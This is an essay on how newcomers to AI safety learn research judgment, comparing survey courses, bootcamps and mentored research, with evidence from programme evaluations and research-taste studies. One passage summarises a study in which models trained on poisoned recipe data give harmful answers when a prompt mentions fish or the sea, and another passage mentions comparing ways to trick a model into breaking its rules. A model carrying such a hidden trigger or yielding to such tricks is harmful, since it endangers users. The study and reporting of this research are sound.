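A 30-hour survey course would save participants as much time overall as it takes if it stopped one in sixty from spending a year, about 1,800 working hours, on an agenda they would have rejected had they known the alternatives. This assumes that people choose better after the course, not just differently. A weekend project takes only about 16 hours, so by the same reasoning it would also be worth doing if it occasionally saved someone from a job they would dislike.

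### Nanda's exchange with a reader

In the comments on Nanda's 2025 guide, a recent graduate asked how long to spend comparing agendas, worried that everything they learned afterwards would depend on the choice. Nanda recommended a weekend project to find out whether a person wants to do interpretability. But if their priority was to think deeply about theories of change, or how a line of work would make AI go better, he said that was "a different matter" and that trying things was "not as helpful".

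Nanda's concession applies to much of the difference between bootcamps and survey courses, but he did not say that practice is useless for judging theories of change or that reading is enough.

The graduate's question also assumed that the newcomer already understood the alignment problem, for example from BlueDot's course, so Nanda was advising someone who had already done some surveying. BlueDot quotes him calling its course "one of the best low commitment ways to learn about AGI Safety". BlueDot chose that quotation for its own advertising, but it fits his advice. He objects mainly to people who keep comparing options indefinitely.

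He told the graduate that many people entering the field spend all their time looking for the best thing to do and forget to do anything. The graduate recognised the habit. They kept following links to articles that told them to do something else, and believed each one until they found the next. They thought they had learned much less this way than they would have by trying something.

A course with a fixed end limits the time someone can lose like this. BlueDot expects its graduates to go on to practical work. It names ARENA among the programmes they can apply to, and BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4* includes ARENA's interpretability material as an optional resource. Nanda and BlueDot disagree more about how much reading should come first than about whether newcomers need both reading and practice.

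### Can participants check what they repeat?

A participant can finish a survey course able to describe every major agenda and the usual objections to it, but unable to tell whether any of those objections is correct. Clifford, in *Thread*, asked people who had taken AGI Safety Fundamentals what they got out of it. One said they now knew the vocabulary, the main threat scenarios and the rough approaches well enough to fit new facts into existing categories. This helps a newcomer follow a conversation, but it could also make them slow to notice when a category is wrong.

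Discussion can change people's opinions a great deal without giving them new evidence. According to notes on a BlueDot course, one participant raised their estimate of the chance of disaster from 10 to 50 per cent after thinking through how the world might respond to the sudden arrival of a very powerful AI system. The change may have been right, but they made it without testing anything.

Something similar may have happened after the interpretability debate. *Does Safe AI mean nothing bad can ever happen?* presents the conclusion the discussion group wrote together afterwards. Asked whether mechanistic interpretability can lead to safe AI, the group answered "not on its own", which is close to what one team had been told to argue. That team may have had the better arguments, but a reader can't tell from the conclusion whether the participants reached this answer themselves or were persuaded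 by a case they'd spent the session building.

Course designers have tried to make it hard to get by on memorised phrases. Before BlueDot's 2024 session on scalable oversight, each participant researched one approach. In the session, they had seven minutes to explain it to a partner without looking at their notes. The partner then had to be able to explain from memory:

- what the approach is
- how it makes human feedback more effective at aligning AI
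- why it might not work
- how much it would help in the best case.

A few of the partners did this in front of the whole group, and the people who had taught them said whether the summary was accurate. The last question is especially useful because an approach can work as intended and still solve only a small part of the problem.

The exercise reveals when someone has learned only the name of an approach. It is less likely to reveal a false claim in the reading, because the person checking the summary is usually another newcomer who learned about the approach a few days earlier. A knowledgeable facilitator might notice the error. Participants in Clifford's thread valued being corrected. One liked being able to use the wrong terminology or say something that made no sense, because the corrections revealed gaps they had not known about. In weeks when they put in more effort, they also read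 related work and tried to learn enough to spot weaknesses in the assigned readings.

Survey courses include a few small tests. In Ngo's course, participants play a version of the debate game and are told to keep statements short and not talk too fast, because otherwise the honest side wins too easily. In BlueDot's 2024 session on RLHF, participants spend seven minutes trying to make a chatbot show a known failure, such as repeating the user's opinions back to them. The organisers had managed to reproduce eight of the ten failures on their list. These tests are quick and informal, but they let participants compare a claim with what a model does.

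A better reply to the objection is that some mistakes can be corrected without an experiment. Before joining the first round of AI Safety Fundamentals in 2021, one participant had assumed that any very intelligent AI would pursue large-scale goals. They reasoned that developers train AI with an objective function, a measure of success, so a superintelligent AI would try to reshape the world to score well on it. A reading by Ngo showed them that this did not follow, because how a system was trained does not by itself determine what goals it has, or whether it has goals in this sense at all.

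Later that year, the participant noticed that Ngo had made another reading on the question optional and that the remaining required readings took goal-directed AI for granted. They pointed this out, and Ngo agreed and changed the readings. This is only one case, and the participant was probably not typical. But someone who can find an undefended assumption in the course's curriculum is doing more than repeating what it taught them.

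The reply doesn't cover claims about what is inside a model. Participants in BlueDot's 2024 interpretability session learned about dictionary learning, the approach behind sparse autoencoders. They spent nine minutes discussing the idea in pairs and, later, seven minutes browsing features that researchers had already found. That was enough time to see that some of the features looked convincing, but not to find out how much of the model's behaviour the features explained or whether changing one would have the effect its label suggested.

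## Whether strategic judgment comes only from mentored research

According to a third view of how people learn research, they acquire strategic judgment only by doing research under someone who already has it. On this view, neither a bootcamp nor a survey course can teach it, because a person could finish both without ever choosing a research direction and finding out whether the choice was good.

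Researchers often say that hardly anyone does great work without having worked for a great researcher. Nobody seems to have good statistics on this, and great researchers can pick the most promising students, so the pattern could appear even if the students learned nothing from them. A better argument that strategic judgment comes only from mentored research starts from how many examples a person has to see before they can judge well.

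### Projects, mentors and papers as training data

Nanda compares a beginner's intuition to a neural network before training. The network starts with random settings and gives useless answers. It improves by working through many varied examples and adjusting when its answers are wrong. For a researcher, an example is a decision whose quality they later learn, and there are three places to get one:

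- Their own projects work like reinforcement learning. They try something, wait, and find out how it went. The feedback comes from the real problem, but it can take months, and one disappointing result does not show which of many decisions caused it.
- A mentor provides labelled data. The student describes an idea and hears within minutes whether it is any good, and why.
- Papers are a large but biased dataset. Ideas that failed seldom reach publication, so a reader sees mostly successes. Many papers also contain mistakes and arbitrary choices, which a beginner may take for good practice.

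Feedback on a research idea comes much faster from a mentor than from an experiment. A machine-learning experiment might take a month, or about 160 working hours, to set up and run. A mentor can comment on ten ideas in an hour, which is about 1,600 times as fast.

Even a modest improvement in judgment matters a lot, because research decisions build on one another. Suppose a project succeeds only if the researcher makes four good decisions in a row. Raising the chance of getting each decision right from 60 to 80 per cent raises the chance of success from 13 to 41 per cent. One master's student saw a similar difference between two supervisors, a PhD student and a professor. After being stuck on some mathematics for several hours, the student would make more progress in an hour with the PhD student, and the professor would then find something that worked in fifteen minutes. The professor was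 quicker at the algebra, but the student thought the professor's sense of which next step was most promising mattered more.

Nanda recommends that students use each conversation with a mentor to test their predictions. Before asking whether to run experiment A or B, the student predicts the mentor's answer and the reasons for it. If the prediction is wrong, the student works out what the mentor knew or noticed, then restates the argument in their own words until the mentor agrees they have understood it. A reader can do something similar with a paper by stopping after the introduction to guess the method and results.

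Nanda tells beginners without a mentor to leave research taste until later, partly because people learn faster from a mentor. When a reader of his 2025 guide asked how to tell, before running any experiments, whether a question was worth asking, he advised them not to worry about it until they had learned to do research at all.

Beginners tend to become convinced of their ideas too early, and seeing results also helps with this. Some of the people Nanda mentors start out far too attached to a flawed idea and respond badly to criticism, and he finds that watching a few exciting ideas fail helps them a lot. He thinks it is useful to pursue such an idea once or twice, ideally in a project short enough that the failure takes up only a few days.

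### Cheaper feedback

Most people cannot get a mentor's attention whenever they want it. In *Research Taste Exercises*, Olah suggests five ways to get more feedback than a researcher's own projects provide:

1. Write down a list of research ideas and ask a mentor to rate each from 1 to 10. Think about the ratings, then discuss the ones that still seem wrong.
2. Notice when other people try an idea from the list, and compare their results with what you expected.
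3. Ask researchers why they work on their problems and how they chose them.
4. Read about the history of science, and consider why some people pursued important directions that their contemporaries ignored.
5. Ask where your own taste, and that of the people around you, has been wrong in the last few years.

Only the first exercise requires a mentor. The second lets a researcher see real outcomes with almost no effort, because someone who brainstorms regularly has tens or hundreds of ideas for every one they can try, and other groups will test some of the rest. It works only if the researcher wrote down a prediction beforehand, since it is easy to believe afterwards that one knew the result all along. The other three provide reasons and comparisons but don't show whether a particular idea is good.

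Olah also describes researchers who start on a problem by accident and then cannot leave it. He suggests that every year or two they spend a week or two listing the most promising directions and asking which they would choose if they were starting again.

### A rough count of the feedback

The counts below illustrate how much the sources of feedback differ, and they are based on guessed assumptions. Someone gets a tactical signal when they make a decision within a project and soon see evidence of whether it was right. A strategic outcome is the result of a project whose problem the person chose. A verdict is a more experienced person's opinion of a strategic choice or argument.

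| | Tactical signals | Strategic outcomes | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-week bootcamp | 165 | 0–1 | 2 |
| Eight-week survey course | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| A year of projects alone | 460 | 3 | 0 |
| A year of projects with a mentor | 460 | 3 | 92 |

The bootcamp figure assumes fifteen days of exercises with ten signals a day, then a five-day capstone with three signals a day and two comments from a teaching assistant on the choice of project. The survey course includes a small hands-on test every other week and two useful comments from the facilitator each week. The year of mentored research has 46 working weeks, with two tactical signals a day and three projects of about fifteen weeks each. The mentor comments on two ideas at each weekly meeting.

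On these assumptions, a bootcamp provides about 41 tactical signals a week, four times as many as ordinary research, because somebody prepared the exercises in advance. But many of those signals concern code. The capstone's outcome is the only possible strategic signal, and it is weak because it shows whether a topic was manageable in five days, not whether the topic mattered.

A year of projects (say, three) does not solve the problem either. Suppose people who choose projects well succeed 70 per cent of the time, and people who choose badly succeed 50 per cent of the time. A good chooser then has a 78 per cent chance of at least two successes in three projects, and a bad chooser has a 50 per cent chance. At least two successes would therefore be very weak evidence that someone chooses well.

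Almost everything the student learns about strategy during the year must then come from the 92 verdicts, so the case for mentored research depends on whether those verdicts are any good.

### When intuition deserves trust

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about expert intuition. Kahneman had documented errors in intuitive judgment, and Klein had studied how firefighters and other experts decide well under pressure. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that observable cues predict what will happen, and the person must have learned those regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess players and firefighters work under such conditions, while stock pickers and long-range political forecasters do not. Kahneman and Klein also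 agreed that a person's confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to whether it is right.

Tactical judgment in machine learning meets both conditions fairly well. The same bugs and misleading correlations recur across projects, and a researcher can usually check a suspicion the same day. Reinforcement learning is a partial exception, because results vary so much with the random seed that a researcher can draw the wrong conclusion from a single run.

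Feedback on strategic judgment comes late and is hard to interpret. The field may also lack stable patterns to learn from, because AI models change so fast that a research direction that failed on the systems of 2022 might work on those of 2026, and much alignment research is about systems that do not exist yet.

A mentor can therefore have excellent intuitions about one part of the job and poor ones about another. Kahneman and Klein thought this was common among professionals, who often do not notice where their expertise ends. A senior researcher may sound equally sure that an experiment lacks a control and that a particular agenda will matter in five years, but the first judgment may deserve much more trust.

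Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to spot patients who were about to develop typhoid. He was infecting them himself, because he felt their tongues with his fingers and did not wash his hands between patients. An influential researcher could similarly help bring about the results they predict. If they assign several students to a direction they believe in, and the students publish papers that other people cite, the direction can look as promising as the researcher predicted.

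### Predicting which of two methods works better

Kahneman and Klein's conditions suggest that experience may not make people good at choosing research, but this needs to be tested directly. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether researchers can tell which of two ideas will work better.

They took each pair of methods, and the benchmarks used to compare them, from a single conference paper, so that differences in set-up between papers would not distort the comparison. The method that won on more benchmarks counted as the better one. For example, a person might read about two ways to trick a language model into breaking its rules and predict which would succeed more often.

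For the human baseline, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing. They had written an average of 18.6 papers each, and 68 per cent of them had published on the topic they judged. Five researchers judged each of the 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes per pair. The majority vote was right for 22 pairs, or 48.9 per cent, about what random guessing would achieve. Counting only the best researcher on each topic raised the figure to 60 per cent, but Wen and colleagues chose the best researchers by their scores on the same pairs, so some of them may have been lucky.

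The experts' tastes did not have much in common either. Individual answers matched the majority vote 75 per cent of the time, but five people tossing coins would match their own majority 69 per cent of the time. The experts also tended to overrate ideas with complicated mathematics.

With only 45 pairs, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, so the experts may have had modest skill. Wen and colleagues also chose difficult pairs. But the result does not support the belief that publishing in an area makes someone good at predicting, from a description, which method will perform better.

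Their experiment with a language model gives more reason for hope. GPT-4.1, even with a tool that searched earlier papers, scored only about 52 per cent on the full set of 1,585 pairs. After Wen and colleagues trained it on 6,000 earlier pairs with the winners marked, it scored 77 per cent. The trained system scored 64.4 per cent on the 45 pairs that the experts had judged, and 63.6 per cent on a set of unpublished projects, whose results it could not have read. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) similarly reports that small models trained on results from public leaderboards did as well as, or better than, much larger models without that training.

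So the descriptions did contain cues that predict success. The environment seems regular enough for this kind of judgment, but people lack feedback. Someone who completes three projects a year would need 2,000 years to see 6,000 outcomes.

This weakens the claim that judgment comes only from mentored research, because published results can also supply examples with known outcomes. A learner could read descriptions of two methods, write down a guess, and then check the results table. At nine minutes a pair, they could judge about 200 pairs in the 30 hours of a survey course. Nobody has shown that 200 examples would improve a person's predictions. Given the same training as GPT-4.1, the weaker GPT-3.5 improved only from 45 to 54 per cent, which suggests that examples help most when the learner already knows a lot. The exercise would also teach people to predict which method wins on a benchmark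 without teaching them whether the benchmark measures anything important.

### Rating ideas before anyone has tried them

Mentors more often judge a single proposal than choose between two finished methods. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compares experts' ratings of research ideas before and after someone carried them out.

The ideas were all ways of prompting language models. Human researchers had written 19 of them, and a system using Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. In an earlier study, expert reviewers had rated the written ideas. Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea from a topic they knew. Each researcher tested the idea without changing its core and wrote a short paper. The experiments took an average of 103 hours. Another 58 reviewers rated the papers without knowing where the ideas had come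 from.

Reviewers who saw only the written ideas gave the AI's an average overall score of 5.4 out of 10 and the human ideas 4.6. After the experiments, the AI's ideas scored 3.4 and the human ideas 4.0, a difference too small to be statistically reliable with so few ideas. The AI's scores fell more than the human scores on all four measures that both groups of reviewers used, and these differences were statistically reliable.

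The scores for individual ideas are more relevant to judgment. If reviewers could recognise good ideas on paper, the ideas they rated highly should have done well later. The correlation between overall scores before and after the experiments was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas, where 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 none. Both groups were small, and with only 19 human ideas, the true correlation for that group could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. The later scores also don't establish which ideas were good, because they came from different reviewers and depended partly on how well someone had done the experiments.

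Si and colleagues also looked at the reviewers' comments. When reviewers had only a proposal, many assumed that the method would work and asked how interesting it would be if it did. Once they had results, they noticed that the gains were small, that the comparison left out obvious competing methods, or that the method cost too much to run. Reviewers had praised one AI idea for its plan to have native speakers judge the outputs. The researcher who carried it out used an automatic judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the paper for this. Researchers replaced human evaluation in this way for six of the AI's ideas, but excluding those six did not change the overall finding.

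Someone who has run experiments might have noticed at once that the plan would cost more than anyone would spend on it. A person who only reads proposals has less chance to learn to spot this, which is a point in favour of practice. But the reviewers who gave the first ratings were experienced, so practice alone did not make their ratings reliable. Olah's first exercise relies on similar ratings. A mentor who knows the student's skills and can ask questions for half an hour may do better, but neither study tested that.

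### How far safety researchers agree

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton studied how ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged AI safety proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. For each question, four of the researchers scored the proposals, then discussed their scores in pairs and could revise them. To see whether the discussions had helped, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, which had held a separate discussion.

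The researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better 53 per cent of the time before discussion and 49 per cent afterwards. Agreement reached 68 per cent only for judgments that people still held with strong confidence after discussing them, which were fewer than a fifth of the total.

These figures measure agreement, but they also limit how accurate the judgments could be. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, that every researcher identifies it with the same probability p, and that their errors are independent. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong:

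agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 53 per cent then implies that p is about 62 per cent, and agreement of 68 per cent implies that p is 80 per cent. If researchers share some mistakes, the true figures would be lower, because shared mistakes raise agreement without raising accuracy.

So an ordinary verdict from a researcher like these would carry some information, but not much. More senior mentors might do better. The proposals had also been through several rounds of filtering, so they may have been harder to tell apart than a beginner's good and bad ideas. Agreement rose to 83 per cent when a researcher's scores for two proposals on the same question differed by at least two points out of five and the researcher was strongly confident after discussion, although this covers only about 19 comparisons. A student should probably give more weight to a mentor who says an idea is terrible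 than to one who slightly prefers another idea.

In the recorded discussions, 17 per cent of disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, and 9 per cent because one did not know about relevant earlier work. A conversation can correct both. In another 23 per cent, the researchers had different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would carry over to new situations or how future AI systems would behave. In 21 per cent, they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. Participants in survey courses argue about these same expectations and priorities, and a mentor's experience does not obviously settle them.

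### What reading alone can teach

Two experiments with language models suggest that reading can teach a good deal, even though experts find it hard to judge proposals. Neither experiment measures strategic judgment, and models are imperfect stand-ins for human readers because they have read far more than any person could.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with long-term impact, which they measure by citations. They collected 720,341 pairs of papers matched by field and date, and trained models to predict from the titles and abstracts which paper in each pair had more citations. The best model was right for 82.7 per cent of 1,000 test pairs, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 Thinking, which scored 81.6 per cent without this training. The best model did equally well on papers published later than those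 in its training data. A version trained only on computer science papers also improved at predicting citations in physics and mathematics.

A reader can therefore learn from abstracts what a field will find interesting. Citations depend on results, but also on fashion and on how many people work in an area. Someone who trained their taste this way would learn to agree with the field, even about agendas it overrates. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that citations are an imperfect measure and that some important papers attract few at first. They also trained a model to propose ideas, but other language models judged the proposals and nobody carried them out. The experiment by Si and colleagues shows that trusting such ratings is risky.

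Roytburg and Shi (2026), in *Can Frontier Models Autocomplete Safety Research?*, tested a more tactical skill. They showed seven language models only the main finding from each of four recent safety papers and asked them to propose the follow-up experiments. Each model could make up to 64 proposals at a time, and another model checked whether any matched an experiment in the paper.

The results depended more on the paper than on the model. Between them, the tested models guessed all eight hidden experiments from one paper but only two of seven from another. In the harder paper, researchers had trained models on a mix of harmless recipes and recipes for poisonous fish. Those models behaved well on standard questions but gave harmful answers when a prompt mentioned fish or the sea. The tested models correctly guessed that the researchers had varied the share of poisonous recipes and had tried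 to remove the problem with further safety training. They missed the other five experiments, which concerned inoculation prompting, a technique in which developers openly ask a model to misbehave during training in the hope that it will behave well otherwise.

Even after Roytburg and Shi revealed one of the five, the models found its closest relative in only about a quarter of runs. Some of the models' other suggestions were sensible, such as giving the model being studied to a tester who knew nothing about its training, to see whether they could find what triggered the harmful answers. But a proposal counted only if it matched what the researchers had done, so a good idea they had not tried scored nothing.

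The test also covers only four papers and has no human baseline. A commenter noticed that its check for whether models had memorised the papers flagged a model released before the paper came out, which therefore could not have memorised it. The authors accepted that the check was poor, but both they and the commenter doubted that memorisation had affected the main results.

Extensive reading seems to be enough to anticipate many of the checks a sceptical reviewer would demand. It helped less with connecting a finding to a technique from a different line of work, which the authors thought would take closer familiarity with the literature. A person might gain that familiarity from a mentor or from a broad survey. Beginners can try the test by reading a paper's main result, listing the experiments they would run next, and comparing the list with the rest of the paper. They would be practising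 tactical judgment, because the problem is already chosen.

### When the mentor is wrong

A student with a mentor may learn the mentor's mistakes. When a neural network trains on data with randomly wrong labels, the errors tend to cancel out as it sees more examples, but if the labels are consistently wrong, the network learns the error more thoroughly. A mentor who overrates one agenda is making a consistent error, which will appear in most of those 92 verdicts a year.

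Some researchers conclude that students should ignore their mentors. In a reply that Olah collected in *Research Taste Exercises*, Christian Szegedy wrote that most of his research mistakes came from heeding the criticism of mentors he respected, and that people at first dismissed most of his best work as useless or uninteresting. Sergey Gorbunov advised students not to listen to established researchers, who have their own agendas, though he acknowledged that students could reject his advice for the same reason. He suggested using graduate school to try unusual ideas and fail as often as necessary.

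Olah thought there was a lot of truth in Szegedy's remark but warned of survivorship bias, since it is easier to find researchers who ignored their mentors and succeeded than those who ignored good advice and got nowhere. He added that people differ in scientific maturity, and suspected that many PhD students would struggle to set their own research agenda from the start, though others would thrive. A beginner who rejects a mentor's judgment has to rely on their own at the stage when Nanda thinks people are most likely to be confidently wrong.

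Asking several mentors helps if they make different mistakes. If three people each judge correctly 62 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 68 per cent of the time. Three people from the same laboratory would probably improve on one person's judgment much less, because they are likely to share blind spots. A student gains more by asking someone who works on a rival research agenda, or who has abandoned the mentor's agenda.

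Students can also check a mentor's track record. If a mentor predicts that an experiment will fail because of a confound, the student can run it and find out within days, and after twenty such predictions they will have a fair idea of how far to trust the mentor on experiments. To check the mentor's judgment about research agendas, they can ask what the mentor recommended three or four years ago and what came of it, but there will be only a handful of cases, and the mentor may remember the successful ones best. The student will still have to judge many of the mentor's arguments for an agenda on their merits, much as a participant in a survey course judges the readings.

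## What the programmes' own evaluations show

Organisers of both kinds of course have published evaluations, mostly of satisfaction, skills and career plans. Two of these evaluations come closer to research judgment. ARENA's organisers aimed to improve participants' inside views in the 2023 run, and BlueDot's staff assessed in 2024 how well participants could tell good research ideas from bad ones.

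### Inside views at ARENA

In their report on the 2023 run, O'Rourke and McDougall explain why they think they succeeded in improving participants' technical skills and careers. They do not assess whether they met their third goal, improving participants' inside views. Their exit survey asked participants how they had changed their minds, but they do not report how views on alignment shifted.

The programmes could have measured changes in participants' judgment even without a "correct" belief to check people against. For example, they could have asked participants before and after the course to give the best argument for scalable oversight and to name a result that would make them abandon it. Researchers who work on scalable oversight could then have graded the answers without knowing which were written before the course.

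Sixteen people answered the exit survey, and the published counts are for skills and careers:

| After ARENA, I have… | Strongly agree | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| practical skills I would need in my ideal job | 14 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| more valuable connections in the field | 13 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| a clearer idea of independent research (after the capstone) | 9 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| knowledge I had lacked for my career plans | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
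| more confidence that I fit the field | 5 | 7 | 3 | 1 |

The question about independent research comes closest to measuring judgment, but only 15 participants answered it. A participant can also learn what research is like day to day without getting better at choosing a research question.

O'Rourke and McDougall wanted better evidence than self-reports, so they planned to grade future capstones on depth of understanding, originality, teamwork, communication and engineering. A capstone could score well on all five even if its question was not worth asking.

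To their surprise, several participants left more interested in governance, although the course aimed to produce technical researchers. So a bootcamp can change people's minds about what matters, even towards topics its exercises do not cover. The cause may have been the talks or the other people in the office, and nobody knows whether the change was for the better.

ARENA's current criteria for success no longer include views on agendas.

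### Skills and jobs after the bootcamps

ARENA surveyed all 26 people who finished its eighth run, once before the first day and again on the last day. It had done the same with the 29 participants in its seventh run, which took place in January and February 2026. ARENA chose those 29 from about 370 applicants. All the figures below are participants' average self-ratings out of 10.

| | Seventh run, before and after | Eighth run, before and after |
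|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability | 3.7 → 7.0 | 3.7 → 6.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.0 → 7.0 | 3.0 → 6.0 |
| Evaluations | 4.5 → 7.9 | 3.7 → 7.3 |
| Building a PPO agent | 5.5 → 9.0 | 2.9 → 7.6 |
| Designing an evaluation | 6.4 → 9.3 | 5.0 → 8.1 |
| Confidence that AI safety is the right career | 8.3 → 8.7 | 7.4 → 8.7 |

In the eighth run, confidence in building a PPO agent rose by 4.7 points, compared with 3 points for reinforcement learning as a whole. The PPO rating is also easier to believe, because someone who got a PPO agent working during the course knows they can do it.

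The rating for designing evaluations is harder to interpret because some participants were still unsure what makes an evaluation strong. Its rise to 8.1 may show only that participants had learned to build one.

ARENA tried to check the ratings by asking participants at the end how accurate their first answers had been. In the eighth run, most thought their answers had been about right, a significant minority thought they had underestimated themselves, and two thought they had overestimated themselves. This helps in judging the starting ratings, but it is also a self-assessment.

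Participants in the eighth run also guessed that learning ARENA's four weeks of material alone would have taken them an average of 9.6 weeks: 2.6 for the fundamentals, 2.4 for interpretability, 3.3 for reinforcement learning and 1.3 for evaluations. The seventh run's average was 9.4 weeks. One participant said the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work, rather than the speed. If many people feel the same, the 9.6 weeks understates ARENA's value, because most of them would never have finished alone.

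Confidence in the career rose more in the eighth run than in the seventh, but only because the eighth group started lower, and both groups ended at 8.7. This question measures commitment, which could easily grow during five weeks among people who have already chosen the field.

At the end of ARENA's eighth run, six of the 26 had full-time jobs in AI safety starting within four months. All six had confirmed those jobs before the course began, so the jobs are not evidence of the course's effect. Six others were in hiring processes, two of which came about through their time at ARENA. Another eight were applying for jobs, so a later follow-up could show more.

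ARENA also asked what participants had found most valuable and counted 39 themes in their answers. Skills and knowledge made up 18, personal connections 12, confidence to do the work 5, and career prospects and direction 4. One person valued finding out what people in the field "seem to think is important". Knowing other people's opinions is useful to a newcomer but falls short of an inside view. Participants repeatedly said they learned the most about the wider field at lunches and dinners, so these meals worked somewhat like an informal survey course.

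Redwood Research reported that participants rated the first MLAB highly. Many were surprised by how much they liked implementing things, and some by how little of the main curriculum was about alignment. The limited alignment content was deliberate, because Shlegeris thought that alignment research on machine-learning systems needs basically the same skills as understanding those systems in general, so people could apply the skills to alignment later.

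Redwood Research hired three teaching assistants and three of the 28 participants, and a fourth participant turned down an offer. About two thirds of the participants were students who could not start a job straight away, which leaves perhaps nine or ten who could. Four offers is a lot for a group of that size, but Redwood Research had watched the participants write code for weeks and would have known whom to hire even if the programme had taught them nothing.

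### Attendance and projects at BlueDot

BlueDot has rebuilt its technical course since 2024, so the figures from that year describe an older version, which had weekly learning sessions followed by a project. Jones (2024), in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, reports that 74 per cent of participants attended the last learning session and 36 per cent submitted a project, up from 17 per cent in the previous round, in early 2023. For comparison, he cites completion rates of 2 to 15 per cent for eight-week online courses in general.

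Participants liked the course and gave its core readings and videos an average of 4.35 out of 5, across more than 6,000 ratings. In the groups that tried out each session first, participants agreed so much when voting on contested statements that staff tested new ones. That is slightly worrying in a course meant to expose people to disagreement, although the choice of statements may explain it.

The June round did better on projects than the March round. Jones (2024) reports in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* that 50 per cent of participants submitted a project and that judges rated 56 per cent of the submissions as high quality, up from 42 per cent in March. Multiplying each round's submission rate by its high-quality rate shows that 28 per cent of all participants produced a high-quality project in June, compared with 15 per cent in March. Attendance late in the learning phase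 was slightly lower, at 67 per cent compared with 71 per cent in March (Jones's later figure), perhaps because BlueDot had added a week.

Participants may not have learned more in June, however. BlueDot had introduced templates for the proposal and the write-up, shown people examples of good projects and publicised the marking criteria. Staff, facilitators and contacts had marked the earlier rounds, but in June BlueDot recruited judges through public advertisements and tested them on a sample project. Jones does not report whether the two groups would have given the same project the same mark.

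Jones also assessed research taste, which he defined as the ability to tell good research ideas from bad ones. Judging mainly by their projects, he thought most participants were going from "poor" to "okay". He thought the proposal template had helped quite a lot. By contrast, he found that participants picked up knowledge of the field very well, and most of those BlueDot interviewed could recall the gist of the main techniques.

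This is only a staff impression, with no test at the start for comparison, and Jones was assessing his own course. He had reason to be generous, though, and his verdict was still lukewarm. It fits the objection that a survey course teaches people to describe agendas better than it teaches them to judge research. It is weak evidence against survey courses in particular, because nobody applied the same standard to ARENA's capstones. A project of about 20 hours is also a small sample of a participant's taste, and a good idea can look poor if the participant has trouble with the code. Many participants did have trouble with the code and asked for more help with it.

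### Evidence from later programmes

Another way to compare the courses is to see how their graduates do at the next stage. In the summer of 2022, the Center for AI Safety ran ML Safety Scholars, a ten-week online programme with readings, discussions and programming assignments. Woodside, who managed it, tested whether any of several background factors predicted graduates' grades. Having completed AGI Safety Fundamentals or a similar reading group did not significantly predict them, and neither did an earlier online machine-learning course or advanced mathematics.

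The result is weaker than it sounds. Only 29 per cent of the 63 graduates, about 18 people, had taken part in such a reading group. With so few, the analysis could easily have missed an advantage of half a standard deviation. The analysis of grades also excludes another 41 students who had dropped out. Grades on assignments and an exam also measure something quite different from choosing good research.

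MATS, the mentoring programme, has more relevant data. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 round. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, one of its unsigned analyses, covers 393 applicants who had taken a structured test in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction. Mentors ranked 47 per cent of those in the top grade as people they might take, compared with 12 per cent of those in the bottom grade. A randomly chosen ranked applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one about 63 per cent of the time.

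MATS also gave applicants a general score, mostly for research experience and technical skill. This score predicted the mentors' rankings about as well as the taste test did, but the two scores were almost uncorrelated (0.03), so the test may measure something that a strong CV does not show. However, MATS had already filtered applicants by the general score, which tends to shrink correlations. The mentors also seem to have seen the taste scores, which would make the test look more predictive than it is. The rankings are only mentors' opinions, formed before the applicants had done any research for them.

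MATS (2026) found that coding test scores in three earlier rounds predicted who was admitted but had almost no relation to how mentors later rated them. ARENA selects people partly with a coding test, so its intake may be much better than average at programming without being much better at research. However, MATS has no mentor ratings for the people it rejected, so a very low coding score might still predict poor performance.

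The rest of the application was not very informative either. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that application data could explain 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in mentors' ratings in three successive rounds, each with between 55 and 67 people. Mentors rated several skills separately, but people who scored well on one tended to score well on all. This looks like a halo effect, in which a good general impression raises every mark, and it makes the ratings a poor way to isolate research judgment.

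MATS asked applicants which courses and programmes they had done, and to rank the risks from AI. It scored each ranking by how closely it matched a reference order. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that this score predicted mentors' rankings of applicants better than the number of courses and organisations that applicants ticked. A high score shows agreement with whoever wrote the reference order, which may not reflect good strategic judgment.

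MATS could easily compare ARENA and BlueDot graduates on the taste test. It would have to allow for people who had done both, and for a fault in the form that swapped two of the panels asking for details of courses and programmes. MATS recommends BlueDot to applicants who want general familiarity with AI safety and ARENA's curriculum to those who need engineering skills.

Job figures are even harder to use. *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, a review from outside the programmes, found that the most impressive figures often came from the least careful documents. For example, LASR Labs, a London research programme, gives its figure of 90 per cent of alumni in AI safety or security work only in recruitment posts. ARENA and MATS publish reports that give more modest figures and state their limitations. Even so, the 123 alumni who answered MATS's 2025 survey did so voluntarily, and the analysts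 warn that successful people were more likely to reply.

### Why the figures cannot be compared

Of the 26 people who finished ARENA's eighth run, 12 had a doctorate or were working towards one, and 8 had already worked or done research in AI safety. A course with participants this strong could look effective even if it taught them nothing.

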